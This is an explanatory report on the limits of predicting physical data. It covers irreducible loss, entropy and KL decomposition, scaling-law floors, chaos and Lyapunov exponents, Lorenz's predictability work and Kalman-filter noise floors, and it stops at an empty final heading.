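# Limits on predicting physical data: chaos, measurement noise and irreducible loss

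## What an irreducible loss is

Training adjusts a prediction model, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature or the next word of a sentence, to reduce its average loss. The loss measures how far each prediction was from what actually came next. For most kinds of data, the average loss cannot reach zero. The irreducible loss of a task is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach, given the inputs it sees and the target it has to match. The rest of a model's loss is reducible, and a better model, more data or more computing power can in principle remove it.

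Limits on predicting sensor readings, video and laboratory measurements come from the physical system and from how people record it. Much of the argument about limits on language models concerns the claim that a model trained to predict human writing cannot exceed the people who wrote it, but physical data have no author in that sense. Chaos makes small errors in the known starting state grow until they dominate the forecast, at a rate measured by the system's Lyapunov exponent. Measurement noise adds to each reading an error that the rest of the record does not determine. Unobserved state is anything that affects the next reading but is missing from the data, such as soil moisture under a weather station that records only air temperature.

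### Log loss and a biased coin

Cross-entropy loss, or log loss, scores probabilistic predictions. The forecaster assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the loss is the logarithm of 1/q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a forecaster who announces a 90% chance of heads loses 0.152 bits on each head and 3.322 bits on each tail. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per flip, which is the lowest possible for any announced probability.

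| Announced chance of heads | Average loss (bits per flip) | Entropy of the coin | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 70% | 0.637 | 0.469 | 0.168 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.677 | 0.469 | 0.208 |

The forecaster who announces 99% does worse than the one who announces 70%, because each of the rare tails then costs 6.6 bits.

The split in the table holds in general. Write p for the true probability of an outcome and q for the announced one. Then log(1/q) = log(1/p) + log(p/q), and averaging over the outcomes as they really occur gives

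average loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

H(P) is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on Q. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's probabilities Q from the true ones P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. When the predictor is given an input X and predicts a target Y, the entropy becomes the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty left in Y once X is known. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates this term with the loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which assigns every outcome its true probability given the input. For a stream of data, X is the whole past, and the irreducible loss per step is the entropy rate, the average new information in each step.

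### Squared error

Many models of physical data output a single number and take the squared difference from the measured value as their loss. The best such prediction is the average of the target given the inputs, and the loss splits again:

average squared error = average Var(Y|X) + average (prediction − E[Y|X])².

Suppose that, for a given set of model inputs, noon temperatures have a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A model that predicts 15 °C has a mean squared error of 4. A model that predicts 16 °C has a mean squared error of 5, of which 1 is avoidable.

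Log loss and squared error can give different measures of how hard a task is. If a fair coin decides whether a reading is +1 or −1, the floor is one bit under log loss and 1 under squared error. If the values are +100 and −100, the log-loss floor is still one bit, but the squared-error floor is 10,000. Converting between the two floors requires an assumption about the shape of the scatter. For a bell curve with variance σ², the entropy is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits. *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026), a study of models that fill in hidden gene-activity values, used this formula to convert a fitted squared-error floor into about 2.30 bits per hidden value. The conversion assumes equal scatter for every gene, but the study's plots show that the scatter differs. The entropy of a continuous quantity also depends on its unit. Switching a length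 from metres to centimetres adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, without making it harder to predict.

### Inputs and resolution

That last oddity arises because the entropy of video is undefined until we specify both what the predictor sees and how finely the target is recorded.

Extra information in the inputs can lower the average floor but never raise it. A predictor that sees ten earlier frames of a video has a floor no higher than one that sees only the last frame. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (Han, Saria and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reversible re-encoding of the inputs does not change the irreducible loss, since a predictor could undo the encoding. A transformation that merges distinct inputs may destroy information about the target. Under log loss, the floor then rises by exactly the number of bits destroyed, and more of the degraded data cannot recover them. Earlier scaling formulas treated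 poor data as a smaller supply of good data, so they kept the floor constant. The paper's argument rules out a constant floor whenever the damage is irreversible.

Coarsening the target, by contrast, lowers the log loss because it leaves fewer alternatives to choose between. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, shrank the same collection of about 100 million web photographs to three sizes and trained models to predict them one colour value at a time. The fitted floor was 602 nats per image at 8×8 pixels, 2,026 at 16×16 and 6,806 at 32×32 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Per colour value, however, the floor fell from 3.13 nats at the smallest size to 2.21 at the largest, presumably because neighbouring pixels in a finer image resemble each other more. Comparing two floors therefore requires checking both the resolution and whether the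 loss is per image or per colour value.

For continuous signals, the irreducible loss depends on the resolution of the record, and the way it changes with resolution can help distinguish noise from deterministic chaos. In *Chaos or Noise*, Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues divide the range of a signal into cells of width ε, record only which cell the signal is in, and measure how much new information each reading adds. For a noisy signal sampled at fixed intervals, this amount grows as −ln ε once the cells are small, so each halving of the cell width adds one bit of unpredictable detail per reading. For deterministic chaos, it levels off at a finite value, because the finer record of the past improves the prediction enough to offset the extra detail that must be predicted.

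### Randomness and curable ignorance

In principle, then, one could shrink ε to see whether a system is random or deterministic. In practice, there is usually too little data to make ε small enough. Cencini and colleagues compare a chaotic rule with a non-chaotic one that receives small random kicks, and the two are practically indistinguishable at every resolution coarser than the kicks. They also discuss an experiment that recorded about 150,000 positions of a particle drifting in a liquid. Its conclusion that the molecules moved chaotically depended on assuming that the system was deterministic. By one estimate, distinguishing chaos from a particular non-chaotic alternative would have taken at least 10³⁴ data points.

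A forecaster can often leave that question open, because the floor at a fixed resolution is the same either way. It matters more whether anything could lower the floor. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it belongs to the outcome itself and epistemic when it comes from the predictor's ignorance, and textbooks commonly add that more data reduces the epistemic kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample that can be restated with two measuring sites. One hidden flip of a fair coin fixes every reading at site B, while each reading at site A is a separate, unrelated coin flip. If all the training data come from site A, even a million readings leave the prediction for site B as uncertain as it was without data, though a single reading from site B would remove that uncertainty.

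Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce, and uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce. The loss at site B counts as reducible because a predictor that happened to contain the right information about the coin would have no loss there, although a record from site A cannot provide that information.

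Measuring unobserved state can reduce the loss it causes. The practical rule in *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, is that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features of each sample reduces aleatoric uncertainty. Adding a soil-moisture sensor to the weather station changes the inputs, which creates a new task with a lower floor. The floor for the old task, which uses air temperature alone, doesn't change.

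Some disagreement about irreducible loss is only about words. *Position* (2025), an essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools of thought about the error of a weak family of models. One calls the error irreducible because no amount of data removes it within that family, while the other calls it reducible because a better family could be chosen. This report defines irreducible loss over every possible predictor, so it counts error due to the limitations of a particular architecture as reducible.

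### The scaling-law form

Nobody can test every possible predictor, so researchers estimate the floor by extrapolation. They train models of increasing size, or with increasing data or computing power, and fit a curve to the losses. Henighan and colleagues fitted

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α,

where x is the quantity that grows, and x₀ and α are constants that set how fast the loss falls. L∞ is the loss that remains as x goes to infinity. For 32×32 images α was about 0.1 when x was training compute, which means that ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about a thousand times the compute.

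The formula resembles the split into entropy plus divergence, and Henighan and colleagues interpret L∞ as an estimate of the data's entropy and the shrinking term as an estimate of the KL divergence. The fitted terms equal these quantities only if several conditions hold. The loss must be a log loss on fresh data from the same source. With unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute, the model family must be able to match the true distribution exactly. The models in the fit must be trained far enough, because a curve of loss against model size is misleading when the largest models have not converged. The power law must also continue with the same exponent far beyond the last measured point.

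The final condition is the hardest to check. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two published formulas to models of program code. The Chinchilla formula, which adds a constant to power laws in model size and data, gave a substantial floor, while the Farseer formula gave one close to zero. The paper's argument for a near-zero floor is that any long enough passage in a finite collection occurs only once, so its continuation is certain. That is true of the collection, but it does not follow for the process that produced the code, which would continue to produce unpredictable code in new files.

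Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion*, also interpret L∞ as entropy, but then fit a curve with no constant term to five models. The curve fits well, with an exponent of only 0.0147, but over such a short range a very slow decline towards zero looks much like a faster decline towards a floor. Their loss also includes a penalty for image distortion, so even a well-estimated constant would not be an entropy. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text together, describes the constant as a floor set jointly by the data and the prediction objective, and reports that the fitted exponents are sensitive to the constant's value.

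A loss curve can also flatten well above the irreducible loss because the computation is too hard. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained models on a cellular automaton, a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, that a fixed rule updates 48 times. The first row completely determines the last, so the irreducible loss is zero. Under rule 30, the models' loss did not improve. Secure pseudorandom generators are the extreme case. They stretch a short random seed into a long string whose entropy is no more than the seed's length, yet almost every bit looks like an independent coin flip to any observer with realistic computing time.

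### What an ideal learner loses

Even an ideal learner cannot get below the irreducible loss. Solomonoff induction, proposed by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, is the standard model of such a learner and shows why. The method considers every source of data that a computer program could simulate, including random ones, and gives each a starting weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that source. It predicts with the weighted mixture of these sources, and those that predict the data well gain weight as more data arrive. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that this class of sources includes any physical system that we know of.

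The bound on its loss takes three steps, which *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) sets out in detail. Call the true source μ and the mixture M. Since μ is one ingredient of M, the mixture gives any record x at least μ's share of the probability: M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), up to a constant factor. Taking logarithms gives

log 1/M(x) ≤ log 1/μ(x) + K(μ).

If we average both sides over records from the true source, the left side becomes the learner's total log loss, and the first term on the right becomes the entropy of the source. The learner's excess loss over that entropy, summed over all time, is therefore at most about K(μ) bits.

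If the shortest program for the 90% coin is 1,000 bits long, then after a million flips the ideal learner has lost about 469,000 bits to the coin's entropy and at most about 1,000 more to learning the bias. After a billion flips, the entropy loss is about 469 million bits, while the bound on the learning loss is still about 1,000. The total loss stays finite only when the source is fully deterministic, with an entropy rate of zero. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* puts the number of mistakes in that case on the order of K(μ).

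No computer can run the full method, and the guarantee weakens for approximations to it. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total log loss, averaged over all sources by weight, is within η bits of the ideal mixture's. Its extra squared error on a particular source μ can still reach the order of η · 2^(K(μ)). This is because a source may always produce an opening to which the mixture assigns very low probability. Predicting badly after that opening barely changes the predictor's average loss but can cause large errors on that source. For a source with a 40-bit description, a gap of a millionth of a bit allows an extra squared error of around a million. Averaged over sources by weight, the extra error is only of order η, so the large failures are confined to sources that were rare in training.

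## How chaos limits prediction

If a forecaster's picture of the starting state of a chaotic system is off by a small amount δ, the error after a time t is about δe^(λt), where λ is the system's Lyapunov exponent. Let Δ be the error at which the forecast stops being better than some baseline, such as always forecasting the long-run average. Setting δe^(λT) = Δ and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

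T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The formula assumes that the forecaster knows the equations perfectly, so the only error is δ, the error in the starting state. Halving λ would double the horizon, but because the horizon depends logarithmically on δ, halving δ adds only ln 2/λ, the time in which an error doubles.

The best-known worked case comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced the motion of a fluid layer heated from below to three equations:

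X′ = −10X + 10Y

Y′ = −XZ + 28X − Y

Z′ = XY − (8/3)Z

X is the strength of the overturning motion, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and Z is how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The solution spirals around one steady state, crosses to a second one, and keeps switching between the two at irregular intervals. One loop around a steady state takes about 0.7 time units.

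Numerical estimates put λ for this system at about 0.906 per time unit, so errors double every 0.77 time units, or about once per circuit. An error of 10 is comparable with the normal swings of the variables, so it is a reasonable choice for Δ.

| Error in the starting state | Horizon (time units) | Horizon (circuits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.6 | 11 |
| 0.00001 | 15.2 | 22 |
| 0.00000001 | 22.9 | 33 |

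Each thousandfold improvement in the initial measurement extends the forecast by ln(1000)/0.906, or about 7.6 time units. Better thermometers might be enough for the first such improvement, but the third would be far harder to achieve and would extend the forecast by the same amount.

*Predictability*, a long review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, derives this formula and then calls it "too naive to be of actual relevance" for realistic systems. One reason is that λ is a long-run average. Errors grow faster from some states than from others, so the horizon varies between forecasts. The other is that λ describes errors so small that the equations act on them almost linearly, while real forecasts start with errors of finite size and end with large ones. Researchers therefore often use a model instead, running it twice from slightly different states and comparing the results. Lorenz (1982)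 noted that most estimates of how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted came from such comparisons.

### From a horizon to a loss

Lorenz's 1963 paper also argues for a limit on prediction without using a Lyapunov exponent. Suppose the weather records include two states that differ by no more than the errors of observation, but different weather followed each. A forecasting scheme given the same input must give the same forecast, so it would be wrong at least once. Lorenz pointed out that this holds whether or not the atmosphere is deterministic. The spread of outcomes that follow one recorded state is the irreducible loss for that state, measured by Var(Y|X) for squared error or H(Y|X) for log loss.

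For log loss, the Kolmogorov–Sinai (KS) entropy measures exactly how much of this spread chaos produces. Cencini and colleagues tested for noise by recording only which cell a signal was in at each step. Any such record has an entropy rate, and the KS entropy is the highest rate that any choice of a finite number of cells can give (strictly, the least upper bound). For a chaotic system, the result of their test settles at this value, which is finite.

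Pesin's identity, named after the mathematician Yakov Pesin, connects this entropy to the Lyapunov exponents. A system with several variables has several exponents, one for each independent direction in which an error can grow or shrink. Start with all the states inside one small cell. As time passes, this blob stretches along the expanding directions and flattens along the contracting ones. The flattening soon takes it below the width of a cell, where the record cannot register it, but the stretching spreads it over more and more cells. Their number grows as e raised to the power t times the sum of the positive exponents. Each occupied cell is a possible outcome that the starting reading failed to rule out, so

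KS entropy = sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents.

This identity holds only under further conditions. In general, the entropy of a smooth, invertible system is at most the sum of its positive exponents, as Hasselblatt and Pesin (2008) state in *Pesin entropy formula*. Pesin proved equality for systems whose long-run distribution has a smooth density over the space of states. Many physical systems, including Lorenz's, don't meet this condition. Friction and heat loss shrink any volume of starting states in the Lorenz system to 0.00007 of its size in a single circuit, so the solution ends up on a set with no volume, where no smooth density can exist. Equality still holds if the long-run distribution is smooth along the expanding directions alone, in which case it is called a Sinai–Ruelle–Bowen (SRB) measure. Lai-Sang Young (2013), in *Mathematical theory of Lyapunov exponents*, explains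 that, for systems with a positive exponent, equality holds exactly when the distribution is an SRB measure.

When the condition fails, some of the stretching, which Young calls "wasted expansion", produces no uncertainty. For example, a rule on the interval from 0 to 1 might stretch the left third over the whole interval, do the same with the right third, and throw away anything in the middle. Distances triple at every step, so the exponent is ln 3, or 1.58 bits. But a point that never gets thrown away is always in either the left or right third, so a record of which third it is in carries at most one bit per step. The other 0.58 bits come from stretching that only pushes points out of the interval.

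If the Lorenz system satisfies the SRB condition, its entropy rate is 0.906 nats per time unit, which is about 1.3 bits, or a little under one bit per circuit. Lorenz found a similar rate when he plotted each peak of Z against the next one. The points fell almost exactly on a single curve, and his idealised version of that curve doubles small differences at each peak, which corresponds to one bit. He observed that someone who knew nothing of the equations could use the plot to make empirical forecasts. Their accuracy would depend on how exactly the person had drawn the curve and how well they had measured the starting values.

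The horizon and the entropy rate describe the same growth in error, as a thought experiment in Boffetta and colleagues' review shows. You want to send a friend on Mars the trajectory of a chaotic system with one variable, and the friend will accept errors up to Δ. You send the rule once, then the starting state with an error of δ, and the friend computes the rest. When the error reaches Δ, you send the current state, again with an error of δ. Each correction takes log₂(Δ/δ) bits and lasts (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ) units of time. Dividing the bits by the time gives λ/ln 2 bits per time unit. Both δ and Δ cancel because a more precise correction takes more bits but lasts proportionally longer.

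### One new bit per step

The logistic map, a toy model of population growth, turns a number x between 0 and 1 into rx(1 − x). At r = 4 it is chaotic, and simple enough to work out in full. Applied repeatedly, starting from 0.3, it first gives 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943 and 0.0225, with no visible pattern.

The logistic map x → 4x(1 − x) becomes simpler if we write x = sin²(πθ), with θ between 0 and 1. Since 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ), each step doubles θ and drops the integer part. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and drops the first, so 0.10110… becomes 0.0110… and then 0.110…. An error in θ doubles at each step, so the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 2, or one bit per step. The standard form of Pesin's identity, which equates entropy with the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, does not cover this map because the map is not invertible. Young's review gives a version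 for expanding maps that need not be invertible, and it puts the entropy at one bit per step as well.

Recording only whether x is above or below one half still captures the full bit of information per step. The value is above one half when the first two binary digits of θ differ and below when they match. For a typical starting point, the digits of θ behave like fair coin flips, and so does the above-or-below record, so no predictor working from that record can average a loss of less than one bit per step.

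The map is deterministic and creates no new information. All the digits were in the starting value, and each step moves the next one to the front, where an instrument can read it. To know k digits of θ after t steps, a forecaster needs t + k digits at the start. Boffetta and colleagues cite a theorem of Per Martin-Löf that almost every number between 0 and 1 has a digit sequence that no program can compress appreciably, so there is usually no way to predict the unread digits. The exceptions have zero total length on the interval. They include 1/3, which doubles to 2/3, then returns to 1/3, and repeats this cycle forever.

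A computer simulating the doubling rule can run out of digits. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps 53 significant binary digits, so a program that starts from a stored value between one half and one reaches exactly zero after at most 53 steps and stays there. The real system would continue to use later digits of its starting value.

Suppose an instrument reads θ to ten binary digits, and the forecaster has to predict a later reading. One step ahead, the forecaster already knows nine of the ten digits, and the tenth is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each further step replaces another known digit with an unknown one.

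| Steps ahead | Digits still known | Floor under log loss (bits) | Floor under squared error, for the exact value of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.0000003 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00008 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.083 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.083 |

Under log loss, the floor rises by one bit per step until no information about the state remains. Under squared error it quadruples each step, so it stays close to zero for most of the range and then climbs steeply. The same chaotic system can therefore look almost perfectly predictable or impossible to predict, depending on the lead time and the score. An instrument that read ten more binary digits, about a thousandfold improvement in precision, would shift every value in the table ten steps later.

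### Flows with many scales

In all these examples, a forecaster can always predict further ahead by specifying the initial state more precisely. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that for some fluids, shrinking the initial error cannot extend the prediction horizon past a fixed limit. He argued that these fluids, though formally deterministic, are therefore "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems".

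A turbulent fluid contains large swirls, or eddies, with smaller eddies inside them, and so on down. The argument depends on smaller eddies turning over faster than larger ones. An error confined to the smallest eddies ruins the forecast of those eddies almost at once. It then spreads to eddies twice as large, which takes longer, then to eddies twice as large again. The forecast horizon for the largest eddies is the sum of all these delays. Observing finer detail adds another delay at the small end, but each extra delay is shorter than the one before.

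Whether the sum is finite depends on how fast the delays shrink. Let k be the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies, and let E(k) be the kinetic energy per unit of wavenumber. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, give a short derivation from units: if the delay depends only on k and E(k), it has to be proportional to (k³E(k))^(−1/2), because no other combination comes out as a time. For the spectrum that Lorenz assumed for the atmosphere, E(k) falls as k^(−5/3), and the delay shrinks as k^(−2/3). Halving the size of an eddy multiplies its delay by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. Measured in units of the largest eddy's own time, the series is

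1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7.

| Energy spectrum | Delay shrinks as | Sum of the delays |
|---|---|---|
| k^(−5/3) | k^(−2/3) | 2.7 |
| k^(−7/3) | k^(−1/3) | 4.8 |
| k^(−3) | does not shrink | no limit |

With the first spectrum, instruments that resolved ten size classes, down to eddies about 500 times smaller than the largest, would achieve 99% of the maximum prediction horizon, and perfect observation of everything smaller would add only the last 1%. With a k^(−3) spectrum, each halving of the smallest observed eddy size adds a full unit to the horizon, so the horizon has no limit. Lorenz estimated the limit for the atmosphere at slightly over two weeks.

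The same result follows from letting the Lyapunov exponent depend on the size of the error. *Predictability in the large* (1996) defines such a finite-size exponent from the time an error of a given size takes to grow. In a k^(−5/3) flow, an eddy's turnover time is proportional to the square of its velocity, so halving a velocity error makes its growth rate about four times as large. If the growth rate is C/δ², where C is a constant, the time to grow from δ to Δ is (Δ² − δ²)/2C. As δ shrinks to zero, this time approaches Δ²/2C, whereas the logarithm in the ordinary horizon formula grows without limit. *Predictability in the large* also reports that allowing for the patchiness of real turbulence requires no correction to Lorenz's results, though it shortens the range of error sizes over which the scaling applies.

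*The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) gave the 1969 idea its current name, to distinguish it from the sensitive dependence of the 1963 system. That system has only three equations, so it cannot show the effect, which requires an endless supply of smaller and faster eddies.

### Objections to the 1969 model

Lorenz's calculation used an equation for two-dimensional flow but relied on a k^(−5/3) spectrum. Two-dimensional flow stirred at large scales has a spectrum close to k^(−3), the case in which the series diverges. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model*, identify this mismatch as the main objection to the calculation. The objection matters less than it seemed because, as Leung and colleagues recount, Rotunno and Snyder showed that the slope of the spectrum affects predictability much more than the particular equation does.

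For the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid with viscosity, mathematicians have proved that the error at time T is at most L(T) times the initial error, where L(T) is finite. A small enough initial error therefore gives a good forecast for any T, which appears to contradict Lorenz. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two results by examining how L(T) changes as a model resolves finer eddies. If the spectrum is shallower than k^(−3), L(T) keeps growing until the model resolves scales so small that viscosity smooths the flow. To benefit from the theorem, a forecaster would have to observe the fluid at those scales, which is practically impossible for the atmosphere.

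Their own simulations leave the borderline case unclear. At k^(−3), where the delays should not shrink at all, they shrank as k^(−0.05) in Lorenz's model and as k^(−0.24) in a direct simulation of two-dimensional flow, averaged over five pairs of runs. If those trends continued to ever smaller eddies, the limits would be about 29 and 6.5 times the largest eddy's time. But the direct simulation had only four or five size classes in the relevant range, so extending its trend to infinitely many is risky.

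Others doubt that errors mainly spread from small eddies to large ones. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) used equations for two-dimensional flow without viscosity and concluded that many interacting components can make the large-scale motion more predictable. Snyder (2004), in *On the predictability of flows with many scales*, reported that statistical models of turbulence suggest an intrinsic limit on predictability in three dimensions but none in two. Durran and Gingrich (2014) accept that Lorenz's mechanism exists but question whether it is the usual reason forecasts fail. They examined ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found the largest initial errors at the longest wavelengths. In a k^(−5/3) flow, misjudging the largest eddies' speed by only 1% puts at least as much energy into the error as getting eddies a million times smaller completely wrong.

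In 2014, Palmer, Döring and Seregin described the existence of a strict limit for three-dimensional flow as an open question. They found evidence, in idealised simulations and operational forecasts, of a weaker effect that appears only in some states of the atmosphere. It concerns initial errors that are much smaller than weather systems but still much larger than the scales at which viscosity dominates.

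In *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) also use viscosity to argue that a butterfly cannot cause a tornado, because molecular friction damps a disturbance as small as a wingbeat before it can grow. They were replying to Palmer (2024), who had himself called the popular story folklore in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Damping at the smallest scales does cut off Lorenz's series, and below the cut-off, each tenfold reduction in initial error again adds a fixed amount of forecast time. The prediction horizon barely changes, because the terms removed from the series contributed almost nothing to it.

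### Exact states and long-run distributions

Past the horizon, a forecaster can still predict how often x will fall in a given range. The logistic map at r = 4 spends about 20% of its time below 0.1 and only 6% between 0.45 and 0.55, because θ is spread evenly over its interval in the long run. These proportions are the same for almost every starting value, so an error in the starting state doesn't affect them, even when it makes x unpredictable at step 100.

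The best forecast of the distant future depends on how forecasts are scored. Under log loss, it is the system's long-run distribution. Under squared error, it is the long-run average, 0.5, even though the system is seldom near that value. The average loss is then the long-run variance, 0.125. Drawing a state at random from the long-run distribution gives a more realistic forecast but doubles the average squared error to 0.25.

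In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) distinguished two kinds of prediction about such statistics. Predictions of the first kind concern the order of events, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. They depend on the present state, and their skill also eventually decays, because averaging a series that never repeats does not make it repeat. Their skill may decay much more slowly than that of a weather forecast, though, if something that changes slowly, like sea surface temperature, influences the weather. Predictions of the second kind concern how the statistics would change under different conditions, such as a doubled concentration of carbon dioxide. They do not require knowing which state comes when, so the horizon formula does not apply to them.

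Some systems have more than one possible long-run distribution, and the starting state can permanently determine which one prevails. Lorenz called these systems intransitive, and noted that nobody knew whether the atmosphere, oceans and land together formed one. In systems he called almost intransitive, one set of statistics lasts for a very long time before another replaces it. This slow variation makes the coming years easier to predict from the present, but it also makes any record of a few years a poor sample of the long run. Lorenz concluded that the more predictable a climate is from its present state, the harder its long-run statistics are to predict.

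## How measurement noise and hidden variables limit prediction

Imprecise instruments and unmeasured variables limit forecasts even when a system is not chaotic. They cause errors in the estimate of the starting state, and chaos makes those errors grow. For linear systems with random noise, the Kalman filter gives the exact minimum error, so we can see how much each source of error contributes.

### A noisy sensor on a simple system

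Suppose a quantity x changes once per time step and a sensor reads it:

x′ = 0.9x + w

y = x + v

Here x′ is the next value of x, w is a random kick with variance 0.19, and v is the sensor's error, with variance 0.25. The kicks and errors are normally distributed and independent of each other. The long-run variance of x is 1, because 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 = 1. The task is to predict the next reading y from all the earlier ones.

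The Kalman filter is a running estimate of x, together with the variance of that estimate's error. Once it has settled down, each time step goes like this:

1. Before the new reading arrives, the estimate of x has an error variance of 0.30.
2. The reading will differ from the estimate because of the estimate's error and the sensor's error, so the prediction variance is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55.
3. When the reading arrives, the estimate moves a fraction of the way towards it. This fraction, the gain, is the estimate's share of the prediction variance, about 0.546. If the estimate was 1.0 and the reading is 1.5, the new estimate is 1.27.
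4. The correction leaves a fraction 1 − 0.546 of the estimate's error variance, or about 0.136.
5. Multiplying the estimate by 0.9 gives a forecast of the next x and shrinks the error variance to 0.81 × 0.136 = 0.11. The next kick adds 0.19, which brings the variance back to 0.30.

The value 0.30 comes from requiring the variance in the first step, M, to be the same one time step later, which gives M = 0.81 × 0.25M/(M + 0.25) + 0.19. The positive solution is 0.3005. The starting value doesn't matter here because, under standard conditions, the prediction variance converges to the same steady value from any initial uncertainty (*How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, 2026).

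The floor of 0.55 therefore has three parts. The new kick contributes 0.19, the sensor's error on the reading being predicted contributes 0.25, and the remaining 0.11 arises because past readings give only a rough estimate of the current x.

| Information available | New kick | Noise on the target | Uncertainty about the current x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.602 |
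| Full history | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.551 |
| Full history and a second, identical sensor | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.068 | 0.508 |
| Full history and unlimited extra sensors | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.440 |
| Full history from one sensor with half the noise variance | 0.190 | 0.125 | 0.068 | 0.383 |
| Perfect sensor | 0.190 | 0 | 0 | 0.190 |

A longer history helps only a little. In the best forecast, the weights shrink quickly, from 0.49 for the latest reading to 0.20 and 0.08 for the two before it, so three readings already bring the variance down to 0.552. Extra sensors help to locate x, but the forecast is still judged against the first sensor's next reading, which contains an unpredictable error. Replacing that sensor with a better one reduces both the uncertainty about x and the noise in the next reading, but it also changes what is being predicted.

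*A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (Chiani, Petris and Win, 2026) derives the filter's equations from least squares without assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. The filter is the best linear predictor for noise of any shape with the same variances. When the noise does follow a bell curve, no predictor, linear or not, can have a lower squared error, so the filter is a useful benchmark for trained models. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) compares it with a state-space network and a small transformer that must predict systems without being given their equations.

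### Chaos and sensor noise in one formula

The next example is x′ = 2x with no random kicks, measured by a sensor whose error has variance 1. Any error in x doubles at every step, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, the same as for the logistic map at r = 4, but here x grows without limit.

Since the system is deterministic, one might expect a long enough record to reveal x exactly. It doesn't, because old readings lose their value. To estimate the present x from a reading taken k steps ago, a forecaster must double it k times, which also doubles its error k times and gives it a variance of 4^k. Independent estimates combine by adding the reciprocals of their variances:

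1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3.

Even an infinite history therefore leaves an error variance of 3/4 in the estimate of the present x. Doubling x to forecast the next step raises this to 3, and the sensor's next error adds 1, so the prediction variance is 4. *An Explicit Probabilistic Derivation of Inflation in a Scalar Ensemble Kalman Filter* (Popov and Sandu, 2020) gives a formula for the gain at every step of such a system. For x′ = 2x, the gain approaches 3/4 from any nonzero initial uncertainty, which gives the same variance of 4. If the forecaster knew the starting state exactly, the gain would stay at zero and only the sensor noise would remain.

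The log loss of a bell curve with variance 4 exceeds that of the sensor noise alone by ½ ln 4 = ln 2, which is exactly the Lyapunov exponent. The same calculation with any multiplier a above 1 and any sensor variance R gives a prediction variance of a²R. Since λ = ln a, the irreducible log loss per reading, in nats, is

½ ln(2πeR) + λ.

The first term is the entropy of the sensor noise, and the second is the extra loss due to chaos. A sensor with a hundredth of the noise variance would lower the first term by 2.3 nats and leave the second unchanged. Under squared error, the contributions from noise and chaos multiply instead of adding, so the same sensor would cut the minimum achievable loss by a factor of 100.

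With several variables, λ becomes the sum of the positive exponents, which Pesin's identity equates with the entropy of a noise-free chaotic record. *Convergence of Fundamental Limitations in Feedback Communication, Estimation, and Feedback Control* (2009) derives this for linear systems and shows that directions in which errors shrink add nothing. Under x′ = 0.5x, for example, a reading from k steps ago gives the present x with a variance of 1/4^k, because its error has halved k times. A long record therefore determines x exactly, and only the sensor's next error remains unpredictable. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) proves that in linear systems under feedback control, the entropy of the error signal is at least the entropy of the disturbance plus the sum of the positive exponents.

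### Reading the floor off a spectrum

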